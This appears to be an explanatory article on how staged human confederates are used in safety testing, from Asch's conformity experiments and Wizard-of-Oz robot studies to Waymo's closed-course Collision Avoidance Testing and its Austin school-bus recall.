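# Human Confederates in Physical Safety Tests of Robots and AI Agents

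## What does it mean to test a machine with a human confederate?

A human confederate is a person who knows that a scene is staged and plays a planned part in it for the tester. Companies that build self-driving cars have confederates act as pedestrians in front of a car at a chosen moment, and robotics researchers have them walk towards a robot or block its path. The tester then measures what the machine does.

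The practice comes from social psychology, where the test subject was a person. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were confederates, whom Asch had told to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student thought the study was about perception. People ordinarily make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. The 123 students Asch tested this way went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 with five confederates and one unknowing person in each session, according to FORRT's *Conformity*, an entry in a collection on replicated research.

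Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment had similar roles. As Pacific Standard's *The Dangers of Using Study Confederates* explains, a "teacher" gave what he believed were electric shocks to a "learner" in the next room, on an experimenter's orders. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, and Milgram was studying only the teacher's behaviour.

The confederate in these studies is the stimulus, like a flash of light in a study of eyesight, but a person is harder to hold constant. "It's not just like dimming the lights in the room," the psychologist Anna Kuhlen told the magazine, and confederates can distort a result in several ways. JoVE, which publishes teaching videos on laboratory methods, describes them as research actors who secretly take part alongside the real subjects. A subject who realizes this may behave differently. In the few cases where a student grew suspicious, Asch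 stopped the session and discarded the results.

### When the machine is the one under study

A safety test turns this arrangement round. The tester now measures the machine (the "system under test"), and every person present may know the plan. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe crews at the self-driving car company Waymo who meet to go over the scene before they act it out on a test track. The tester has no need to fool anybody. Braking software responds to what the car's sensors pick up, whatever the reason a pedestrian has for being there. (An AI agent that can work out from context that it is in a test is a harder case.)

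The crew's knowledge can still affect the result in another way. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), which presents the conclusions of a symposium on robots that move among people, describes several robots that had a good record of avoiding their developers but then ran into visitors. On later review, the likely cause was that the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way. A person who knows the scene too well may therefore prevent collisions that the robot is supposed to avoid.

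An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving while switched on, from watching the road to steering and braking. Driver-assistance features do not count because they leave part of that task to a human.

A vision-language-action model is an AI model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on jobs like opening a microwave or stacking bowls while a simulated person moved around the same workspace.

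### Who is in the scene

Besides the confederate, a test may involve a participant, someone whose own behaviour or judgement the researcher studies, like Asch's lone student. The word can be confusing because fields use it differently. Kusano and colleagues use "participants" for members of the track crew who act out a scene, whom a psychologist would call confederates.

A bystander has no part in the test and has not agreed to one, but the test still affects them. *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) uses the example of a robot that walks beside its user. If researchers test it in a shopping mall, the other shoppers are bystanders whose behavior the researchers cannot control.

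Two kinds of operator are easy to confuse. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator controls a machine that appears to act by itself. This is a reasonable way to learn how people respond to a robot that hasn't been built yet, but it can't test the robot's safety, because the recorded behaviour is the operator's. A safety operator leaves the machine alone unless something goes wrong, and can then stop it or take over. At Waymo, this is a trained driver behind the wheel, called an "autonomous specialist". After a takeover, the record shows the specialist's driving, so Waymo simulates what the car would have done if the specialist had not intervened.

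The test coordinator runs the session. On Waymo's track, the coordinator receives a written request for a scene, with diagrams showing who moves where and how fast, and assigns people to the roles.

One person can hold two of these roles. Someone instructed to walk down a corridor towards a robot is a confederate, and becomes a participant as well if the researcher then asks how comfortable the encounter felt. Their familiarity with the robot may affect their answer. Industry researchers at the symposium had found that newcomers and robot researchers rate the same robot's manners differently.

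### Two questions that sort the tests

Tests with staged scenes fall into four kinds, depending on whose behaviour the tester measures and whether everyone present knows the scene is staged.

| | Everyone present knows | Someone present does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester measures a person** | A volunteer walks beside a robot in a laboratory and rates it (Hoffman and Zhao) | A student judges lines among confederates (Asch) |
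| **The tester measures a machine** | A track crew acts out a near-collision for a self-driving car (Kusano and colleagues) | A robot patrols a busy corridor so that passers-by meet it head-on (*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*) |

A laboratory volunteer has consented to an experiment and knows that the walk is part of it. The researchers might give half of the volunteers a robot that adapts its path to theirs and the other half a robot that does not, then compare how much each group trusted its robot.

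Nobody in the corridor follows a script. Researchers stage the encounters through their choice of route. They pick a corridor with plenty of foot traffic, wide enough for a person and a robot to pass, and send the robot back and forth until it meets people head-on, without using a confederate. The method is attractive because passersby act naturally, but it also raises a problem because they have not agreed to take part.

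### What a confederate supplies

A tester who runs the machine among the public, without confederates, will wait a long time for a dangerous event. Kusano and colleagues call conflicts in which the car must respond to somebody else's surprising move "exceedingly rare" in the data that Waymo's vehicles collect on the road. Because these conflicts are so rare, Waymo used the number of pedestrians in San Francisco to estimate how likely a crowd of them was to cause trouble. A confederate can produce the event when the coordinator asks for it, and then repeat it. Repeating the event shows whether the first result was luck and, after a change to the software, whether an old fault has come back.

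Repetition lets the tester change one thing and hold the rest constant. Asch did this with the size of the majority. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one confederate, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Adding more confederates made little difference, and the error rate against a majority of 15 was 31.2%. When he kept the majority but gave the student one truthful partner, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. These figures would be hard to get by watching real committees, which differ from one another in many ways at once.

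Confederates can also be deliberately difficult. Most people make room for a robot, so testing it only with considerate people is not much of a test. The symposium researchers wanted tests to explicitly cover erratic and uncooperative people. A confederate can, for example, stand in a doorway and refuse to move for as long as the tester wants. Security testers go further and send people whose task is to deceive.

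All this depends on somebody thinking of the scene beforehand. One remedy is to draw the scenes from records of real behaviour. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a team that samples a large database of human driving so that the selected cases include both everyday situations and rare, dangerous ones.

### A person behind a parked van, in three settings

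Testers stage scenes in simulation, on a closed course or in a laboratory, and they also watch machines in public space. Vehicle regulators now expect car makers to use virtual, track and real-world testing. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion proposal for worldwide rules requires all three types of testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

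One scene shows how the settings differ. A person waits out of view behind a van parked at the kerb, then steps into the lane of an approaching car. A scenario is a written description of who is where, who moves when, and what counts as success. Waymo's core scenarios, which it expects in both suburbs and city centres, include pedestrians who appear from behind parked vehicles. For San Francisco, it added a harder version in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked box truck.

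When the person steps out determines what the test can show. Suppose the car travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 5.6 metres before the brakes act and another 8.8 metres while stopping (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), about 14.4 metres in all. If the person steps out 22 metres ahead, the car stops well short of them. At 11 metres, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and the car hits the person at about 25 km/h. The informative trials are those with a gap of around 14 metres, and a person who moves half a second late shortens that gap by 5.6 metres.

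In simulation, the van, the street and the person are all computer models, so collisions hurt nobody. An engineer can set the gap to 15 metres, then 14, then 13, swap the adult for a child, add fog, and repeat the tests on next month's software. However, the simulated person may not look to the car's sensors as a real person would, and Kusano and colleagues found that a car's performance depends heavily on how faithful the sensor data are. The simulated person may not move realistically either. Zhou and colleagues animate their figures with recorded human motion but script the events and the timing, and they acknowledge that this misses the full variability of human behaviour. The symposium researchers thought simulation was good for finding problems but no replacement for real-world tests.

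On a closed course, a site shut to the public, the van, the confederate standing behind it, the light, the sensor noise and the brakes are all real. Because the confederate could be hurt, nobody should ask them to step out 14 metres in front of a moving car to see whether it stops. The crew therefore stages a gentler version or uses a mannequin. Waymo also records what the car's sensors pick up during a safe run, then changes the speeds or positions in simulation until the scene calls for emergency braking. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists three sources for the company's simulated scenes: logs from public roads, logs from the closed course, and scenes that engineers build from scratch.

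A laboratory serves the same purpose for indoor robots, with a person walking round a blind corner instead of out from behind a van. Laboratory tests give researchers control, which Hoffman and Zhao describe in the context of experiments on people. Researchers can be fairly sure that what they changed caused the difference they observed, but the finding may not hold anywhere else. Laboratory tests are also cheap and quick, which suits a machine at an early stage, when it fails often.

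In public space, testers don't position the van or the person. The car drives with a safety operator at the wheel, and eventually a stranger steps out. The scene is real, but it happens only once, testers don't choose the distance, and the stranger never agreed to take part. Such testing is slow and expensive, and the symposium researchers considered it suitable only for machines that are already reliable. But it can reveal scenes that testers had not listed. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a specialist had taken over and a simulation without the takeover ended in a collision initiated by another road user. Of these cases, 106 matched nothing in the library of scenarios Waymo had built up over years. In 46 of those, a vehicle had pulled out of a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not yet include.

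## What have staged people shown in human-robot interaction research?

Human-robot interaction research studies how people and robots behave around each other. Most of its staged experiments measure the person, and in many, a hidden researcher controls the robot.

### Studies with a hidden operator

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator, or "wizard", does whatever the robot cannot yet do. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (Baptista De Lima, Hough and colleagues, 2026) describes this operator as a confederate.

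In 2012 the roboticist Laurel Riek reviewed 54 of these experiments, published between 2001 and 2011. Wizards most often handled speech (72.2% of the studies) or gestures and other non-verbal behaviour (48.1%). Nearly all the researchers (90.7%) limited what the wizard could make the robot do, for instance by providing a fixed set of phrases, but only 11% limited what the wizard could perceive. Without that second limit, a wizard will often understand a mumbled sentence that speech software would not, so the participant meets a robot that performs better than the real one would.

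Wizards also make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or answering late, and participants cannot tell the operator's mistakes from the robot's. Only two of the 54 studies (3.7%) reported measuring such errors, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Riek therefore proposed that researchers report how many wizards they used, whether the wizards were strangers or members of the laboratory, whether they knew the hypothesis, how the experimenter controlled for their deliberate and accidental errors, and whether the simulation convinced the user.

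Some researchers now report their wizards this way. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a study of a robot arm that handles food, includes a table that follows the guidelines. The experimenter was the wizard. The robot malfunctioned once, and the researchers repeated the affected run. They also kept the participant's workspace separate from the robot's.

When Baptista De Lima and colleagues updated the review with 14 recent papers, they found only two systems that clearly let the wizard change or cancel a movement already under way. In one, the operator of an industrial arm could send a signal that made it back away before it hit the participant. Only three papers discussed delay. One describes a virtual-reality simulation of a small vehicle whose control panel had so many buttons and sliders that a single trained wizard could not keep up, especially when the participant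 said something unexpected.

The interface a wizard uses can change what participants think of the robot. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026), five wizards talked with 25 users through Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask. Each user had three five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas with the same wizard, who used a different interface each time. With the most restricted interface, the wizard watched a video, read a machine transcript of the user's words and chose from scripted replies. Another added live sound. With the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely, and the robot copied the wizard's gaze and facial expressions.

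Users preferred the robot when the wizard wore the headset, and the restricted interface produced the longest silences. The headset version also replaced the synthetic voice with a human one, so it is hard to tell which feature made the difference. Still, users met the same robot head and the same operator throughout, so much of what they rated came from the wizard's equipment in the other room. The headset was also the most demanding interface for the wizards, who all had performing experience.

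### A confederate who cheats

A hidden operator and a confederate can work in the same experiment. *If you Cheat, I Cheat* (Ayub, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studied whether students would break the rules of a task they shared with a robot. In the study, 78 students at Pennsylvania State University took turns sorting cards with Baxter, a two-armed robot that a researcher controlled remotely. The correct way to sort (by colour, shape or number) changed every five to seven cards, and students had to work it out from a "ding" or a "buzz" after each card. The researcher promised students extra course credit if they and Baxter each sorted ten cards correctly within seven minutes. Baxter never did, because the researcher had it place only eight or nine cards, some of them wrongly.

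The confederate, one of two undergraduates hired for the role, arrived at about the same time as the real participant and posed as another participant. The researcher said there was only one set-up, so they would have to take turns, and asked the confederate to go first while the participant watched. In half of the experimental conditions, he followed the rules. In the rest, he looked ahead at the next card, sorted out of turn and put cards in the robot's slots, sighing and shaking his head. In every condition, the researcher then congratulated him on earning the credit.

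Of the 41 students who had watched the confederate cheat, 36 cheated too, compared with seven of the 37 who had watched him play fairly. The first group averaged 13.4 acts of cheating per student and the second 0.9. Half of the conditions also had a written list of the rules on the table, which made no statistically significant difference. Only 24 of the 43 students who cheated said afterwards that they had.

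The effect is very large, but several things could have produced it. The cheating confederate acted frustrated, which the honest one never did. He also demonstrated to participants three of the five cheating methods that the researchers later counted. Seven students cheated without having seen a peer do it, so Ayub and colleagues' conclusion that students cheat only if they have seen a peer cheat is too strong. The researchers also did not run the task with a slow human partner, so it is unclear how much the robot had to do with the result.

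### Staged emergencies and staged abuse

Researchers can also stage an event instead of a companion. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after it had proved unreliable. The volunteers did not know the purpose of the experiment. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. A hidden researcher was steering it, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

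The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it blunder a few minutes earlier.

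Robinette and colleagues then tried worse failures in small follow-up studies, which brought the total to 42 volunteers by Georgia Tech Research Institute's count. The robot stopped moving for several people, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. It pointed others to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still did not go back the safe way they had come. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure, which would put it in the role of Milgram's experimenter.

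The physical staging appears to have mattered. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) gives figures from a later virtual experiment in which a robot offered to lead people to an exit:

| What the person had seen | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No mistake by the robot, no crowd | 75% |
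| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd running the other way | Less than 12% |

The virtual crowd played the role that confederates would play in a real building, and it drew people away from the robot even when the robot had made no mistake. Each person in the smoke-filled hallway decided without such a crowd, so realism is not the only difference between the two experiments. Someone taking part at a computer also has no reason to be afraid.

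A convincing false emergency is difficult to arrange. Participants who panic could get hurt, which is one reason such plans need careful ethics review, and data from participants who realize the emergency is staged are of doubtful value. Volunteers already know they are in some kind of experiment, and those who leave may tell others about it. For this reason, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* recommends running a university experiment of this kind over only a few days and nights. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, later set off a smoke alarm during experiments with 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and 95.28% followed the robot's guidance to a more distant and less familiar exit. The high rate in 2016 was therefore probably not due to a small sample, although people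 may follow a researcher's robot more readily than one they come across in a hotel.

Other researchers have given the confederate a hostile part, which can strain the person playing it. In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*, Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020) had a confederate abuse a robot while several other robots were present. The experiment had 30 participants, who were more likely to intervene when the other robots displayed sadness than when they did not react.

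In a car study, the wizard has to sit inside the car, so Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, hid a driver in a costume that looked like a car seat. They studied 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. People reported seeing no driver but mostly dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. Because a person was steering and braking, the results apply to pedestrians' behavior and not to driving software.

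### Turning the method round

To measure the robot, a researcher has to let it act by itself and control the person instead. Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati named this arrangement "Oz of Wizard" in their 2009 paper, *The Oz of Wizard*. They express the behaviour of the whole system as b = f(r, h, e), where r is the robot, h is the human and e is the environment. In a Wizard of Oz study the researcher controls r and observes the human, while in an "Oz of Wizard" study the researcher controls h, usually with a simplified model of a person, and observes the robot.

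Steinfeld and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that shakes hands. To learn how reliable the grip is, an engineer would need thousands of handshakes with hands of many sizes, and an early version might break somebody's fingers. If no precise model of a person is available, they accept a crude one when the risk to people is high or using people is impractical. They prefer to test a real robot with real people in the setting where the robot will work, and to measure both the robot and the people.

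They also describe an arrangement in which people are present but nobody measures them closely. The developers of a home-assistant robot showed it at public events, including a large open house, and reported that it failed in about 20 of 220 attempts to move a mug to a dishwasher. The failure rate is useful for judging the robot, but it would not by itself show whether visitors crowded the robot on one day and kept their distance on another.

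### A protocol for walking past a robot

Having a person walk a set route is a compromise, because the body and reactions are real but the researcher fixes the path. Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022) built such a test at Google, described in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*. "Social navigation" means moving among people in ways they find acceptable, and a "policy" is the program that chooses the robot's movements. The team wanted a test with real people that other laboratories could repeat and that was cheap enough to run often.

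The researchers defined five scenarios and set up each one at two locations in their building. The last column shows the average ratings from the first location, on a scale where 5 is best.

| Scenario | What the walker does | What the robot should do | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal approach | Walks straight towards the robot | Give way early | 2.9 |
| Intersection wait | Crosses the robot's path without stopping | Slow down, stop, and go on once the person is out of sight | 2.1 |
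| Intersection gesture | Stops and waves the robot through | Stop, interpret the wave and go on | 2.6 |
| Narrow doorway | Goes through a door that the robot also needs | Wait, unless it reached the door first | 1.9 |
| Blind corner | Meets the robot at a corner | Avoid the person, or stop and then give way | 3.1 |

The researchers give the walker a short instruction. For the frontal approach, they point out the line to follow, say where the robot should be when the walker sets off, and add that "the robot is expected to yield". A walker who expects the robot to give way is less likely to step aside and hide a fault, but may also judge the robot more harshly if it doesn't yield.

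Right after each run, the walker becomes a participant and rates four or five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), or gives a 0 if they could not tell or something went wrong. The statements for the frontal approach are that the robot moved to avoid the walker, obstructed their path, kept a safe and comfortable distance, nearly collided with them, and made its intention clear. The researchers reverse the scale for unfavourable statements, so that a 5 counts as a 1, and then average the ratings.

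Pirk and colleagues ran each scenario ten times in each of two places, for a total of 100 runs. The robot used a standard controller that repeatedly calculates its next movements from a mathematical model. Each run took 15 to 45 seconds and the questions took another 20 to 40, so ten runs take roughly 6 to 14 minutes, not counting the time to return everyone to the start. The frontal approach averaged 2.9 in both places. The doorway scored 1.9 in one place and 1.7 in the other, the blind corner 3.1 and 2.7, and the gesture scenario 2.6 and 2.1.

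The researchers then checked whether the result depended on who was walking. They ran the frontal approach 30 times with three different people, whose averages were 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8. To see whether it depended on the day, they ran the same scenario 90 times with one person, in three sets, and got 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. They concluded that batches of up to 30 runs already give meaningful results.

These averages are very close, but the answers behind them vary more. Across the three sets with one person, the average for the statement about a near-collision differed by up to two points on the five-point scale. Changes in other answers offset this in the overall average. The near-collision item matters most to a safety tester, and the overall average is a poor guide to it. Three walkers are also very few to represent everyone who might meet a robot in a corridor.

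The protocol did distinguish a poor controller from a better one. The researchers recorded 300 examples of an expert handling the frontal approach and used them to train a neural network, which picked intermediate points for the standard controller to steer towards. In 20 runs each, the standard controller averaged 2.2 and the trained version 4.3. Agreement that the robot had obstructed the walker's path fell from 4.3 to 1.7. This difference is far larger than any that came from changing the walker or the day. However, the researchers trained and tested the network on the same kind of encounter, so there is little reason to expect an equal improvement at a doorway.

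### The foot at the blind corner

In one blind-corner run, the standard controller did not predict that a person would come round the corner, and the robot drove onto their foot. The contact was brief, and Pirk and colleagues write that an outside observer would hardly have noticed it. The walker noticed it, and strongly disagreed that the robot had moved to avoid them and disagreed that it had stopped to let them pass.

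An observer on site or a researcher watching the video later could easily have recorded this run as a close pass. The person in the scene can notice what they miss, and it helps to ask before the next run blurs the memory. The questionnaire has no item about contact, so the low marks show only that something went badly, and somebody still had to find out what. Averages would have helped little, since the blind corner had the best average of the five scenarios in the first location. A tester who cares about injuries would do better to ask after every run whether the robot touched the walker, and to count each contact separately from the ratings.

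### What counts as good behaviour

Five of the six people who wrote the protocol also worked on *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, which sets out what such a test should look for. It defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. It breaks this down into eight principles: the robot should be safe, cause no annoyance or stress, make its goals easy to understand, be polite, follow social norms, predict what others will do, take the initiative in resolving conflicts, and suit its behaviour to the context. The paper illustrates a breach of the safety principle with a picture of a robot running into a person's toe.

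Mathematically, the first seven principles are extra quantities for the robot to optimise alongside its main task, with weights that depend on context. For example, a robot carrying an emergency drug to a hospital doctor may reasonably cut a few people off. Some of the principles can be measured directly. Researchers on personal space put the "intimate" zone at 0.45 metres and the "personal" zone at 1.2 metres, so a tester can record how far the robot intrudes on either, though a narrow corridor may make this unavoidable. Other principles require asking people for their opinion, such as whether they agree with the statement in Pirk's questionnaire that the robot's intention was clear.

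The guidelines also cover how to write scenarios and include a "scenario card", a common form for describing them. A shared form helps because Pirk's descriptions are deliberately brief. They fix the start and end points but not the person's behavior or appearance, or the surroundings. This makes the scenarios easy to copy in another building, but two laboratories following the same description could reach different conclusions about the robot because one used a brisk walker and the other a hesitant one.

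Pirk's scenarios test initiative less well than any other principle. In most of them the robot does best by giving way, and the researchers describe the ideal robot as one that people would barely notice. Yet two cautious parties can get stuck, each waiting for the other to go. The symposium researchers wanted scenarios that provoke this standoff. At Pirk's doorway the robot is allowed to go first if it arrives first, but the walker then has to rate whether it "made room for me to enter or exit". A robot that correctly took its turn would lose marks on that statement, which may be part of why the doorway scored so low.

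## How do self-driving car developers stage people on a test track?

The best documented example is Castle, a closed course that Waymo runs on a former Air Force base in Merced County, California. The 113-acre (46-hectare) site has wide avenues, suburban driveways, roundabouts and a railway crossing. Employees, whom Waymo has called "fauxes", play other road users there. They jaywalk, cycle and drive erratically on request.

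In one test-track scene that Waymo described in 2020, a person walks out of a portable toilet onto the street. In another, a pile of garbage falls off the truck ahead. Some scenes had never happened to a Waymo car on a public road, and the company expected others only once in hundreds of millions of miles. Some are ordinary, such as following a garbage truck that stops about every hundred feet on a narrow street. Waymo gets the ideas from national crash databases, its test drivers, engineers who want to try out a new function, and employees' own driving.

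Waymo said the library had over 40,000 scenarios, not counting variations on each. Collision Avoidance Testing, a method Waymo published in 2022, evaluates how the cars perform and relies heavily on recordings from the track.

### From a safe walk to a simulated near miss

Collision Avoidance Testing covers events in which somebody else does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

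Engineers first list the scenes, describing each in a fixed vocabulary (who is involved, where each starts and ends, what signs or signals are present, who turns). They add anything that might make a scene harder, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or a low sun, and drop combinations that cannot lead to a conflict. Then they check the list against police crash records, dashcam footage and studies that film ordinary people driving, which also supply realistic speeds.

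Developers stage new scenes when they expand to a new city. Waymo's cars were 50 times more likely to come across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco than in the Phoenix suburbs where the service began. The track crew therefore staged people breaking out of a crowd into the car's path, singly and in groups, at crosswalks and mid-block. In another new scene, a scooter rider starts across a crosswalk and suddenly veers out of it. The crew parked a pickup truck near the corner to hide the rider.

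The crew rehearses the scene and acts it out with safe margins. Engineers then edit the positions or speeds in the sensor recording until the scene requires an emergency manoeuvre. This is the most common way to create a test, according to Waymo's summary of the method. For more dangerous scenes, the company uses mannequins or generates the whole scene by computer.

Engineers then run new software through the edited recording. The simulator doesn't run in real time, so they add the delays of the car's onboard computer. They give each part of the software a processing time that it would exceed only 5% of the time on the road. They also ran the same software through the evaluation about ten times to measure how much chance affected the result. In 95% of cases, the score for a group of scenes changed by no more than 1.5% for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries.

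### An attentive driver as the yardstick

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a raw count is a poor measure of how well the software drives. Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a human driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger. The model's reaction time is based on recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and it is shorter when the surprise develops faster. Engineers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose one maneuver.

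No person drives this well all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

The person behind the parked van shows how the comparison works. On the track, the confederate steps out when the car is 40 metres away, and the car, at 40 km/h, stops with more than 25 metres to spare. The engineer then moves the recorded person closer. Suppose, as before, that the software takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Suppose also that the model driver brakes equally hard but takes 0.9 seconds to react (an invented figure, since the real one varies with the scene). The software needs 14.4 metres to stop and the model driver needs 18.8. If the person is still in the way when the car arrives, the results are:

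| Distance at which the person appears | Software | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| 22 metres | Stops 7.6 metres short | Stops 3.2 metres short |
| 16 metres | Stops 1.6 metres short | Hits the person at 23 km/h |
| 12 metres | Hits the person at 21 km/h | Hits the person at 35 km/h |
| 5 metres | Hits the person at 40 km/h | Hits the person at 40 km/h |

The two drivers have the same outcome in the scenes at 22 and 5 metres. To avoid filling the library with such scenes, Kusano and colleagues make the model driver slower or quicker in fixed steps and test whether its collision rate changes by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, the scenes in that group are too easy or too hard, and the crew collects more scenes.

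In the 12-metre scene, both drivers collide, but the software does so at a much lower speed. This difference shows why Waymo keeps two counts. The first covers collisions of any severity, and the second covers only those in which the estimated chance of a serious injury exceeds a threshold, which is 10% for an adult on foot or on a bicycle and 1.5% for a child on foot. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the student had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A crash like that would add to the first count, but it would add to the second only if the estimated risk exceeded the threshold, regardless of how badly the child was actually hurt.

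The San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict, so that good results with cars could not hide bad results with pedestrians. The software had to do at least as well as the model driver on both measures within the groups, and it did. Engineers then ran the whole evaluation again in simulated light fog.

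This comparison is demanding in some ways, but Waymo controls most of it. The company writes the scenes, grades its own software and decides how quick the model driver should be. It sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so nobody can convert the result into an expected number of crashes per million miles. Kusano and colleagues say that producing such an estimate was not the goal.

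### Seventy runs with mannequins

Before each new launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on the track to check that the simulation doesn't make the car look better than it is. The track tests use the same software, with soft mannequins that a car can hit without hurting anyone. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the car keeps driving itself even if it is about to hit the mannequin.

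Kusano and colleagues then compare the simulator with the track. They require at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which means it did not slow down sooner. They report that the simulator does not understate the number of collisions.

The check is useful because it involves real brakes, tyres and sensors, but it covers only about half a percent of the scenarios, all of them scenes in which everything the car might hit is soft. Comparing totals can also hide errors, because the totals would still match if the simulator missed a real collision in one scene and produced a false one in another. And a mannequin on the track does not react to the car, just as a recorded person does not, so the comparison cannot show how this lack of reaction affects the results.

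### What a recorded person cannot do

A confederate who sees a car coming too fast will stop or jump back, but if engineers move a recording of the confederate into the car's path, the recorded figure keeps walking however fast the car is coming.

In the 12-metre scene, the braking car arrives after 1.26 seconds. A recorded person who starts at the edge of the car's path and crosses at a brisk 2 metres per second has covered 2.5 metres by then and is just clear of a car 2 metres wide, so the simulation shows a near miss. A real person might hear the tyres, freeze after one metre and be hit at 21 km/h. With a slower recorded walker, the simulation can make the opposite error and show a collision when a real person might have jumped back behind the van.

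The loss is modest in a scene this short, because hardly anyone can do much in 1.26 seconds, but it is much larger when an encounter lasts several seconds. A pedestrian at a crosswalk watches whether the car is slowing, and may hesitate or wave it through depending on how the car behaves. A recording made in front of a different car, or an earlier version of the software, shows how the pedestrian responded to that car or version.

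One result from the San Francisco evaluation may illustrate this. In a group of scenes with a pedestrian crossing ahead, a new software release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Kusano and colleagues found that the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the release still met the standard, made no further changes. The extra collisions probably happened because the simulated pedestrian kept to a fixed path and reached the car's lane before the slowing car had passed. On a street, many people would see the car braking and adjust. Engineers who looked only at the collision count might have rejected the more cautious release.

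### School buses in Austin

Collision Avoidance Testing is about how a car responds to surprises. At a stopped school bus, the car instead has to stay still for as long as the bus shows its signals, even if the road ahead looks clear. Driving past the bus without touching anyone does not increase either of Waymo's counts.

All 50 US states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on an undivided two-lane road (Education Week, 2026). In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin, Texas. These failures are unusually well documented because the Austin Independent School District had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

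In a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo's software already had features to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the school bus, and the car drove on.

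Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Engineers identified the fault in October. Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what the filing calls "successful validation".

On 5 November, Waymo told the school district that the updates were in place. The district counted five more violations over the next two weeks. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because the rollout took until the 17th. The district nevertheless demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo declined.

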